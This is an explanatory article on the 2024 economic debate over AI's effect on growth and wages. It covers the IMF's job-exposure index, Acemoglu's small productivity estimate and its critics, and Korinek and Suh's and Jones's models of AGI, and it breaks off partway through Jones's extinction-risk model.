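# The 2024 debate on AI and economic growth: modest forecasts and AGI scenarios

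## The question in 2024, and the IMF's count of jobs exposed to AI

Economists who study artificial intelligence (AI) and growth ask how much AI will change output, wages and living standards. Their published answers in 2024 differed widely. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that AI would raise US productivity by a total of no more than 0.66% over ten years. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modeled the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task humans can. In one of their scenarios, output grows by 18% a year, which would make an economy more than five times as large after a decade.

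Staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to governments in difficulty, published a note on 14 January 2024 about the jobs that AI could affect. Korinek and Suh's paper came out in March and Acemoglu's in the spring. In June David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, asked where AI companies would find the $600 billion in revenue needed to justify their spending on data centers. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay "Machines of Loving Grace" in October. In December a journal published Charles Jones's model of how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth.

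### Output, productivity and tasks

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. It can grow because more people work, because firms install more machines and buildings (capital), or because the same workers and capital produce more. Economists measure the last of these as total factor productivity (TFP), the output from given amounts of labor and capital. A technology usually adds less to TFP than to GDP, because better technology also makes it worthwhile to install more capital. Acemoglu's 0.66% refers to TFP and Korinek and Suh's 18% refers to output, so the figures don't measure quite the same thing, but no conversion comes near to closing the gap between them.

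The IMF staff, Acemoglu, and Korinek and Suh all used some form of task model, in which output comes from many tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation shifts tasks from people to machines. How much the economy gains then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task or input can replace another. Suppose software reads every scan in a hospital instantly and at no cost, while nurses remain as scarce as before. If the elasticity is below 1, the shortage of nurses limits how much the free scan readings can add to the hospital's care. If it is above 1, the hospital can work around the shortage by using more of what has become cheap.

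It also matters whether a figure is a yearly rate or a total. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per person in the United States, the usual stand-in for the technological frontier, has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years. Growth of 2% a year compounds to 22% over ten years. A total gain of 0.66% over ten years is less than 0.07% a year, which would be hard to see in national statistics.

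### Forecasts from before 2024

Two forecasts from 2023 set expectations. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, estimated that AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years, or roughly 0.7% a year. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that AI and other automation technologies together could add 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points to annual growth in advanced economies. That adds up to 16% to 40% over a decade, but not all of it would come from AI.

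Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had asked the more extreme question of whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100, which he called explosive growth. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Davidson explained the acceleration by a loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880 because people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose, and growth at the frontier has been roughly steady since 1900. AI that could replace workers in both production and research would restore the loop, since extra output can buy more AI systems much as it once fed more people. Ordinary growth models typically give the same result once capital can replace labor. But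 a few tasks that resist automation might hold back everything else, and 30% is far outside anything on record. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson found, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average below 5% a year to 2100, though the survey had no questions about advanced AI. He concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain.

### How the IMF staff measured exposure

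In the IMF note *Gen-AI*, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) started by counting the workers in 142 countries whose occupations are highly exposed to AI. Exposure means that AI could affect the work, for better or worse. They took the method from *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, an IMF working paper by Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023).

The exposure index itself is older, and comes from Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans. They listed 10 applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, and 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension. A crowd of online respondents scored how closely each application relates to each ability: oral comprehension scores 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition. Adding up an ability's ten scores gives its exposure, A. For each occupation the index is then a weighted average over the 52 abilities,

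exposure = Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I),

where L is how prevalent the ability is in that occupation and I is how important it is. A high value means that AI overlaps with what the job demands. It leaves open whether AI would help the worker or replace them.

To separate the two, Pizzinelli and colleagues built an index of complementarity, θ. From O*NET, a US government database of occupations, they chose 11 features of working conditions that might lead a society to keep a human in charge, or make a machine hard to use alone. They grouped these into five components: communication, responsibility, physical conditions, criticality (how grave an error would be, for instance) and routine. A sixth component is the education and training the job requires. Each component is scored up to 100, and θ is their simple average divided by 100. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the features using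 their own judgment.

Oral surgeons show how the index works. They answer for their patients' health, work within arm's reach of them, can do grave harm by a mistake and train for many years. Their θ is 0.78, the highest of any occupation; the lowest, 0.31, belongs to hand cutters and trimmers, and the median is 0.58. Pizzinelli and colleagues discount raw exposure according to the formula

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − 0.31)).

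For the oral surgeon, the bracket is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53, so just over half of the raw exposure remains. All of it remains for a hand cutter, and 73% remains for the median occupation.

For the headline count, the IMF staff sorted occupations by whether their exposure and complementarity were above or below the median for each index, rather than by the adjusted score. Judges are high on both, because AI handles text well but few societies would let it sentence people unsupervised. Clerical workers and telemarketers have high exposure and low complementarity, so they count as at risk of displacement. The two publications classify surgeons differently. Pizzinelli and colleagues put them in the low-exposure group, while Cazzaniga and colleagues list them among the highly exposed jobs that AI is likely to support.

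### The results, and what "high" means

Almost 40% of the world's workers are in high-exposure occupations by this count. The shares by country group, as percentages of all employment, are these:

| Country group | High exposure | of which high complementarity (AI more likely to help) | of which low complementarity (AI more likely to replace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60% | 27% | 33% |
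| Emerging markets | 40% | 16% | 24% |
| Low-income countries | 26% | 8% | 18% |

The common summary that about half of exposed workers stand to benefit holds only for advanced economies. In low-income countries, fewer jobs are exposed, but more than two-thirds of those are jobs AI might replace. Most of the difference between countries comes from their mix of occupations. Nearly 70% of workers are highly exposed in Britain, which has many professionals, managers and clerks, compared with 26% in India, where farm, craft and elementary work dominates. Within countries, the jobs at risk are spread fairly evenly from low to high earners, while the jobs AI may support are concentrated near the top.

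The weakness of the 40% figure is how it defines "high" exposure. The threshold is the median occupation, so half of all occupations count as highly exposed whatever AI can do. The 40% is the share of workers in that half. If every AI application became twice as capable, the ranking would stay the same and so would the 40%. Pizzinelli and colleagues had warned that the index was "not apt to provide a headline figure" for the absolute number of exposed workers. Three months later, the IMF note, which all five of them co-wrote, included such a figure.

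The ranking is also uncertain. When Pizzinelli and colleagues reconstructed the Goldman Sachs measure of exposure from its published description, it correlated negatively with theirs, though they lacked the original code and advised caution. The IMF staff also assumed that an occupation involves the same tasks in every country. *Workers’ exposure to AI across development stages* (2025), a working paper from the Polish research institute IBS, uses country-specific data on tasks and finds that workers in low-income countries are much less exposed than those in rich ones, largely because of differences within occupations. The IMF's 26% for low-income countries is therefore probably too high.

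### Why exposed does not mean lost

The figure "40% of jobs exposed" is easily misread as "40% of jobs lost", because "exposed" ordinarily suggests danger and the figure is usually quoted without the complementarity split needed to interpret it. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, has added to the difficulty by describing AI's effect on employment as a tsunami. In October 2026, she explained the 40% as "jobs either augmented or downgraded or eliminated", which combines three very different outcomes (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The figure is also sometimes misreported. In a story on the same meetings, allAfrica (2026) gave the share of global jobs affected by AI as 60% in the headline but correctly as 40% in the text.

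An exposure count also does not imply any rate of growth, which depends on how many tasks within the exposed jobs AI takes on, how much it saves on each, how fast firms adopt it and what displaced workers do next. Suppose, for illustration, that exposed work accounts for 40% of an economy's costs. If firms use AI in a quarter of that work within ten years and save 20% where they use it, total costs fall by 2%. If they instead use it in all of that work and save half, total costs fall by 20%, though exposure is still 40%.

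### The simulation for the United Kingdom

To estimate AI's effect on output, Cazzaniga and colleagues fitted a model to the United Kingdom, with households that differ in skill and wealth. AI has three effects in the model: capital takes over some tasks from labor, demand shifts toward occupations that complement AI, and workers in those occupations may become more productive. The model combines tasks through a standard Cobb-Douglas function, in which the elasticity of substitution is 1, so scarce tasks hold back output less than they would at a lower elasticity.

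In every scenario the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers, falls by 5.5 percentage points. The researchers borrowed that number from Britain's experience between 1980 and 2014. The scenarios differ in what else happens:

- **Low complementarity.** Output rises by almost 10%. High earners lose labor income because their jobs are the most exposed, and inequality in labor income falls.
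- **High complementarity.** Output rises by about as much, but demand moves toward jobs that AI supports. The total income of low earners drops by 2% while that of top earners rises by almost 8%.
- **High complementarity and high productivity.** Output rises by 16% and TFP by almost 4%. Everyone gains, from 2% for low earners to almost 14% for high earners, so labor income inequality still widens.

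Wealth inequality increases in all three, because AI raises the return on capital and high earners own most of it.

Much of the 16% gain was assumed rather than produced by the model. For the high-productivity scenario, the staff set the gain so that workers' productivity would grow about 1.5 percentage points a year faster in the first ten years, a value they took from the lower end of the company-level studies discussed in the Goldman Sachs report. They also assumed that firms adopt AI to its full potential, and they compared the economy before and after, which leaves out the pace of adoption. The model's own contribution is the distribution of the gains, which depends on whether AI supports high earners or replaces them. Its TFP gain of almost 4% is about six times Acemoglu's figure.

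### What IMF staff have added since

IMF staff have since carried out a rough test of the complementarity split. In *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026) used millions of online job advertisements to track where employers began asking for AI skills. Five years after the skills appeared, employment in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity was 3.6% lower in US regions with greater demand for AI skills than in other regions. They found no gain in overall employment to offset this. The 2024 note had marked this group as at risk, so the result is some evidence for the index. But the regions may differ in other ways, and the five-year window starts before ChatGPT, so the result partly reflects the effect of earlier AI.

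The IMF's headline estimates have hardly changed. Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, repeated the 40% and 60% figures in October 2026. For low-income countries, she now gives 23% instead of 26%, according to allAfrica, and attributes their lower exposure to slower adoption. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2024 method, which counted occupations and ignored adoption.

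Georgieva wrote that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" so far, three days after telling an audience in Bangkok that some impact was already visible. The written statement may refer to total employment and the Bangkok one to hiring. IMF research on Asia and the Pacific found that employers' demand had fallen by about 10% in highly exposed occupations, and a fall in hiring can go on for some time before it shows in total employment.

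IMF economists have also become more willing to name a growth rate. Georgieva wrote that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade, or roughly 5% in total, somewhat below the Goldman Sachs forecast of 2023. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) includes a scenario in which investment in AI pays off better and sooner than expected. The Chinese financial newspaper 中国证券报 (China Securities Journal) reports in *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026) that world GDP in this scenario is 0.6% above the baseline by 2029, with the largest gains in the United States and Asia. The IMF economists cautioned that the timing and size of any productivity effect were still unclear.

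## Acemoglu's estimate of a small productivity gain

The IMF staff assumed much of the productivity gain in their simulation. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) tried to derive the gain from evidence about individual tasks, and concluded that AI would raise US TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years. His April 2024 draft put the limit at 0.71%. He lowered it that May, and *Economic Policy* published the paper in 2025. The estimate is easy to check because it is the product of four numbers, most of them from other people's research.

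### Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu starts from a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For AI it takes this form:

TFP gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks.

Suppose billing customers accounts for 2% of an economy's costs and new software makes it 10% cheaper. The economy can then do the same billing and free 0.2% of its resources for other uses, so TFP rises by 0.2%. The gain is the same regardless of which industries do the billing or how they depend on one another.

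The formula works in a competitive market because firms hire workers and buy equipment until the last dollar they spend on each brings in a dollar's worth of output. Spending on a task is therefore a fair measure of what a little more of it is worth, and resources that leave the task are worth about as much in their next use. This reasoning fails where a monopolist charges far more than its costs, or where workers who lose their tasks stay unemployed.

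The formula also assumes that the task's share of GDP is fixed, which is reasonable only for small changes. If billing became almost free but was a poor substitute for anything else (an elasticity of substitution below 1), businesses would soon spend very little on it, and further savings would add almost nothing. With an elasticity above 1, the share would grow and the formula would underestimate the gain. Acemoglu applies the formula to less than 5% of the economy and to cost savings of about a seventh, so the error should be slight, but the formula would be a poor guide to the effects of AGI.

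### The four numbers

Acemoglu begins with the tasks that AI could affect. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues judged which tasks in the O*NET database could be done in half the time or less with a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) or software built on one. Those tasks account for about 20% of GDP.

Many exposed tasks would not be worth automating, since a system can cost more to build and run than it saves in wages. Maja Svanberg and colleagues estimated in 2024 that automation would save money on 23% of the tasks suited to computer vision (software that interprets images). Acemoglu assumed the same share for all exposed tasks over ten years. Since exposed tasks make up 20% of the economy, AI would affect 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of it.

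For the saving on labor he averaged the results of two studies from 2023:

- Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs, let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT, and found that it cut the time they needed by about 40%.
- Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed customer-service agents while their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggests replies, and found that agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour.

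The two results average 27%. They measure slightly different things, since solving 14% more problems an hour means spending only 12% less time on each. If both are expressed as time saved, the average is 26%.

Labor is only part of what a task costs. Acemoglu puts its share in exposed tasks at 0.535, so total cost falls by 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%. The whole calculation is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%.

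Acemoglu's estimate is small largely because it treats only 23% of exposed tasks as profitable to automate. If all of them were profitable and nothing else changed, the gain would be 0.20 × 0.144, or about 2.9%. (This calculation is not Acemoglu's.) That is more than four times his figure, but still less than 0.3% a year. A gain above 2.9% would require AI to affect more tasks or save more on each.

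### Hard tasks, GDP and welfare

Acemoglu thinks that even 0.66% is probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In an easy task, such as boiling an egg, the right action reliably produces a result that anyone can check. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard because the answer depends on the patient's history and circumstances, and there may be no clear measure of success to learn from. He assumes that AI saves only 7% of labor costs on hard tasks, about a quarter of the saving on easy ones, which lowers the total to 0.53%. No experiment supports the 7%, but it has little effect on the total, because the 0.53% implies that only about a quarter of the affected tasks are hard.

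Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise GDP by 0.93% to 1.16% over the decade, including the effect of higher investment, or by up to 1.56% if investment responds as strongly as it did to earlier automation. He regards TFP as the better guide to living standards, since people have to give up some consumption to pay for the extra investment.

Acemoglu also argues that GDP could rise while people become worse off. Some new tasks that AI creates, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, earn revenue and so count toward GDP. Using studies of social media, he calculates that harmful new tasks could add 2% to GDP while lowering welfare by 0.72%. His 0.66% estimate of the productivity gain excludes this effect. He has no evidence that most new AI products will resemble social media.

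Acemoglu expects AI to increase wage inequality less than earlier automation did, because exposure is spread more evenly across groups of workers. He finds no evidence that it will reduce inequality in labor income, and he expects capital income to grow relative to labor income. Even tools that help low-skilled workers more than others may not narrow the wage gap, because demand for those workers can fall if their tasks take less labor and no new tasks appear.

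### What Acemoglu leaves out

The 0.66% covers only the automation of existing tasks and help for people who still do them. Acemoglu excludes improvements in work that machines already do, arguing that generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. That is a weak reason to assume this source of growth adds nothing. Electric motors, machine tools and cheap steel raised output largely by improving work that was already mechanical, and the methods behind language models are also useful in robots and fraud detection. In Acemoglu's own model, this kind of improvement always raises wages, whereas automating a new task can lower them.

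He also leaves out the gains from useful new tasks and products. In the Marginal Revolution post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen made this his main objection to the April draft, arguing that the estimated gains are small because Acemoglu assumes AI will do nothing new. Before a product exists, nobody can buy it at any price, so its arrival can be worth much more than a small saving on an old one. Cowen added that much of the benefit may come from driving the least productive firms out of business, which Acemoglu does not consider.

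Acemoglu had given three reasons in the paper: new tasks are hard to measure, the industry is putting its effort into automation and advertising instead, and better uses may require new policies and institutions. Cowen replied that none of this shows the gains would be small. Acemoglu has treated the matter as an open question. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he asked where new tasks for people would come from and said, "I don't think we know those yet."

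The exclusion of faster science matters most for the longer run. Acemoglu considers large scientific advances unlikely to affect the economy within ten years. Cowen objected that if big gains arrive in years 10 to 15, a ten-year figure is misleading even if it is correct. Walsh reports in *A new look at the economics of AI* that Acemoglu names only two changes that would raise his estimate considerably: a larger share of affected tasks, and AI that discovers things such as new drugs or materials.

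In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write that AI already appears to speed up research. They cite the recent apparent solution of the Navier-Stokes problem in mathematics and the use of AI coding tools in AI research. This evidence weakens the case for setting AI's effect on science to zero. Faster research does not yet amount to a gain in TFP, because a new theorem or molecule raises output only after someone turns it into a product or a cheaper process.

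### The same formula with other numbers

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses Acemoglu's formula with different inputs. Its estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of TFP growth a year, with a baseline of 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses a similar formula for three scenarios up to 2030. The table is based on the comparison in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator that lets readers enter their own values.

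| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues: modest | substantial | extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of these where AI is used | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30* | 0.45* | 0.80* |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
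| Percentage points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

*Logarithmic values, equal to cost reductions of about 26%, 36% and 55%.

The exposed share is the largest source of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's, and it is also the weakest of their inputs. They took their figure of 60% from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who used it for the share of workers in occupations above a median exposure score. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that this isn't a share of GDP but assume the two are similar. Replacing the 60% with 20% and keeping their other inputs lowers the gain from 0.68 to about 0.23 percentage points a year, which is still three times Acemoglu's figure.

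Their criticism of the 23% is stronger. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that share at the prices of the time, so applying it to a whole decade assumes that AI will not get cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues also estimated that if costs fell by about 22% a year, roughly the recent decline in the cost of computing, automating around half of the tasks would be cost-effective after ten years. If costs fell by 50% a year, the share would be around 80%. Computer vision is also a doubtful stand-in for language models, which have improved faster.

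The disagreement over savings has less effect. Aghion and Bunel include a study in which programmers gained 56%, which Acemoglu had left out because its task was too narrow. They also point out that the gain in customer service grew from 14% in the first month to about 25% after three. Using 25% would raise Acemoglu's average saving to 32.5%, but his final figure to only 0.80%. Aghion and Bunel use a labor share of 0.57, which they attribute to Acemoglu. In his formula it gives 0.71%, so a lower labor share seems to account for his revision in May.

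Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technologies. They estimated that AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it matched that of the digital boom in the United States around 2000. Both estimates depend on AI being comparable to electricity and computers, which Acemoglu disputes.

Estimates from economists at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, fall in between, at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year. Filippucci and colleagues (2024), in *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence*, stress how the gains are distributed across sectors. If AI makes a few industries much more productive but customers want only a little more of what they sell, workers and spending move to industries where productivity grows slowly, and the economy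 gains less. Hulten's formula does not account for this shift because it holds shares of GDP fixed.

### The fall in AI prices

AI prices since 2024 are directly relevant to the 23%. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI test has been falling 13-fold a year. In early 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found an average fall of 47% a quarter across five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill.

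A 13-fold fall is a reduction of 92% a year, compared with 50% in the fastest case Aghion and Bunel considered. The exact rate is uncertain, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Even the slowest of these, 3.2-fold on a mathematics competition, is a reduction of 69% a year.

Automating a task costs more than the price of an answer on a test, because a firm also has to connect the system to its own data, check the results and reorganize the work around it. Those costs fall more slowly. The price data therefore show that 23% is probably too low for the mid-2030s, but not what the right number is. Cheaper AI alone cannot lift the gain above the 2.9% limit. That would take a larger exposed share or bigger savings, and both have probably grown since Eloundou and colleagues judged the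 models of 2023. Carollo and colleagues cite evidence that newer models can complete increasingly long software tasks.

Acemoglu has hardly changed his forecast. In June 2026 he expected AI to raise TFP by about 0.55% over a decade, automate about 5% of tasks profitably and raise GDP by 1% to 1.5%, as Lichtenberg reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (2026). He told Digital Today that AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by themselves, are closer to aids for particular tasks than replacements for workers. An X-ray technician, for instance, has 30 different tasks.

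He gave more of his reasoning in an essay that July, whose Chinese version is 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). He wrote that less than 5% of work will be fully replaceable within ten years, because AI isn't reliable enough to take over whole jobs and organizations are slow to make the changes this would require. His example is speech recognition. The program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95% accurate in 1997, but corporate takeovers, poor market targeting and compatibility problems kept consumers from getting much from the technology for two decades.

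This is a reasonable answer to the price data, but it changes the basis of the estimate. In 2024 the figure of about 5% came from a calculation of costs, which have since fallen sharply. Acemoglu now defends nearly the same figure by citing reliability and slow adoption, for which he has examples but no comparable calculation.

### What the productivity statistics can show

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Output per hour is labor productivity, which can rise without any gain in TFP. Roughly,

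growth in labor productivity = growth in TFP + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour.

If capital's share is 0.4 and firms install 2% more equipment per hour worked, output per hour rises by 0.8% even if they use the equipment no more efficiently. This effect matters now because companies are spending heavily on data centers. When comparing forecasts, Filippucci and colleagues multiply TFP gains by 1.5 to account for the investment that normally follows. Haskel and Corrado list Acemoglu's estimate as 0.12 percentage points of labor productivity growth a year, the lowest in a range that reaches 3.5.

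If Acemoglu is right, growth of 2.1% would have been about 2.0% without AI. Nobody could detect that difference in two years of data, because recessions, recoveries, changes in the workforce and later revisions all move the figure by more. Aghion and Bunel's baseline would add about one percentage point a year, which should be visible eventually, but not necessarily this early. They note that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, because factories first had to replace a central drive shaft with separate motors and rearrange their machines.

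Carollo and colleagues judge that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity so far and that the recent pickup in US growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The researchers think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually, because its use is spreading, the models keep improving and related inventions are appearing.

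## Two models of human-level AI: wages in Korinek and Suh, extinction risk in Jones

Acemoglu's formula works only for small changes, so it cannot describe an economy in which AI does everything that people do. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) used a task model to work out what happens to output and wages if machines eventually take over most or all tasks. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, asked whether very fast growth would be worth a risk of human extinction.

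### When labor stops being scarce

Korinek and Suh break work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by the computing a machine needs to do each one. Adding a column of numbers takes almost none, while walking over rough ground takes a lot, though people find it easy. At any moment, machines can do every task below a complexity threshold, which rises steadily as computing improves. People can do all the tasks. Output requires every task, and the tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

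Acemoglu hopes that new tasks will keep people in demand, but Korinek and Suh include none in their model. They argue that a new job only recombines small tasks that already existed. Writing prompts for a chatbot, for instance, consists of deciding what one wants, typing it, reading the answer and judging whether to try again.

Let K be the amount of capital, L the amount of labor and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. In such a task, one unit of capital does as much as one unit of labor. If machines do all of these tasks and people do the rest, each automated task gets K/Φ units of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1 − Φ) units of labor. As long as K/Φ is larger, people are the bottleneck and a unit of labor earns more than a unit of capital. As Φ rises, capital spreads over more tasks while workers crowd into fewer. The two amounts become equal when

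Φ = (K/L) / (1 + K/L).

Beyond this point there are more workers than the remaining human tasks need. Some of them work alongside machines on automated tasks, and a unit of labor earns only what a unit of capital earns.

Korinek and Suh give an example with K/L = 10, where the formula gives a turning point of 10/11, or 91%. They hold capital fixed and make tasks very hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of 0.2). Wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, because the work that remains for people becomes more valuable. Wages then fall by about 85%, and they equal the return on capital when machines can do 91% of tasks. Output grows throughout, including by more than a quarter between 83% and 91%. Compared with no automation, output ends up eleven times as high and the wage ends up the same.

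In reality capital would grow, because automation raises its return and people invest more. The extra capital makes labor scarce again. With K/L = 99, labor would stay scarce until machines could do 99% of tasks. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. If some tasks always remain for people and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit to how complex human work can be, machines eventually reach it, and wages then fall no matter how much people invest. Korinek and Suh treat both cases as possible. The argument for a limit is that the brain's computing capacity is finite.

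### The four simulations

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output |
| AGI in 20 years | Machines can do every task by year 20 | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI in 5 years | Machines can do every task by year 5 | They collapse after about 3 years |
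| Burst of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly and the rest slowly, without ever finishing | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Under Korinek and Suh's wage formula and starting values, the wage collapses to about 64% below its initial level in the two AGI scenarios and stays there while output keeps growing.

Output grows by about 2% a year under business as usual. In the long run this rate equals the pace of automation divided by one minus the elasticity of substitution, or 0.01/(1 − 0.5). In both AGI scenarios growth eventually reaches 18%, from the formula

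growth = (A − ρ − δ)/η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2 = 0.18.

A is the yearly output of a unit of capital once labor no longer limits production, ρ measures how impatient households are, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. The last parameter, η, measures how strongly households prefer steady consumption to saving now and consuming more later.

The 18% growth rate depends heavily on A. Korinek and Suh's starting values imply that capital earns about 16% a year at first and 50% after full automation, both before depreciation. If capital earned 30% after full automation, growth would be 8%.

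### Why these are not forecasts

In a footnote to his paper, Acemoglu writes that Korinek and Suh "predict" baseline GDP growth of 100% over ten years and also consider 300%. But "baseline" is only their name for the 20-year AGI scenario. In both AGI scenarios, they assumed a distribution of tasks that makes the share machines can do rise in a straight line to 100% on a chosen date. The dates come from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who guessed in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. Korinek (2024) notes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that Hinton added "but without much confidence".

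In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, Korinek (2023) gave business as usual and each of the two AGI scenarios a probability of more than 10%. That is a reason for governments to prepare for all three, but it is not a forecast of any one of them. Korinek also expected that robots able to do any physical work would probably take longer than five years, which is evidence against taking the fastest scenario literally.

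Two additions to the basic model also change the results. If production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, workers do worse. In a version of the business-as-usual scenario where such a resource receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and labor stops being scarce after 25, even though some tasks always remain for people. Growth eventually stops as well. Automating research has the opposite effect, because faster technical progress raises the return to labor along with everything else, so wages can rise again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh think both forces are likely to matter but do not combine them in one model.

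A society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest, judge and lawmaker. Wages can then keep rising even when machines could do everything, but the economy produces less than it could. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest possible wage growth would begin to slow automation in year 14, and the economy would eventually lose almost all of its potential output.

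### Restrepo on wages after AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion about wages. In his model, AGI can do any job given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. He finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. No wage can exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. For example, a firm that could replace an accountant with computing power worth $40,000 a year would pay an accountant no more than that. Since the number of workers does not grow with computing power, labor's share of income approaches zero even though wages do not.

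To argue that total wages cannot fall, Restrepo imagines a group of workers moving to a zone without AGI and producing things the old way. In an efficient economy, this move could not raise total output, so the workers must already produce and earn at least as much where they are as they would in the zone.

Restrepo's comparison, however, is with an economy that has no computing power. Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation equals the wage with no automation. Today's workers already earn more because of machines, so neither result rules out a large fall from today's wages. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone without AGI would have to compete for them, but he expects AGI to help expand the supply of both.

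How workers fare on the way to AGI depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages adjust smoothly. But if only the algorithms are missing, a breakthrough can suddenly make a skill much less valuable.

### The US labor share in 2026

Labor's share of income shrinks toward zero under AGI in both models. The US share has been falling slowly for decades, and Korinek and colleagues put it at 60% in September 2026.

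This decline began long before generative AI, and Korinek and colleagues judge that AI's effects on the labor market have so far been fairly muted, so the decline does not mark the start of one of Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, the labor share drops from 60% to 45% by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. Wages in office and professional work end up 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other work end up 34% higher, because AI does not take over those jobs and they become relatively scarce.

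Those scenarios leave out catastrophic risks. Jones, a coauthor of the paper, had focused on those risks in an earlier model.

### Jones's rule for how long to run AI

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that humanity can run an advanced AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and each year brings a probability δ that everyone dies. Afterward the survivors keep their higher consumption forever, with no further growth. The chance of surviving the whole run is e^(−δT), so a planner chooses T to maximize

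e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where c₀ is consumption today and u(c) is the utility of living for a year with consumption c. Being dead counts as zero. Running the AI a little longer costs δ × u(c) in expected utility, because everyone might die. It gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption. The planner should stop when the cost equals the gain, which means

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

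The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A typical US estimate values a year of life at $250,000, while consumption is about $40,000 per person, so Jones sets today's value at 6.

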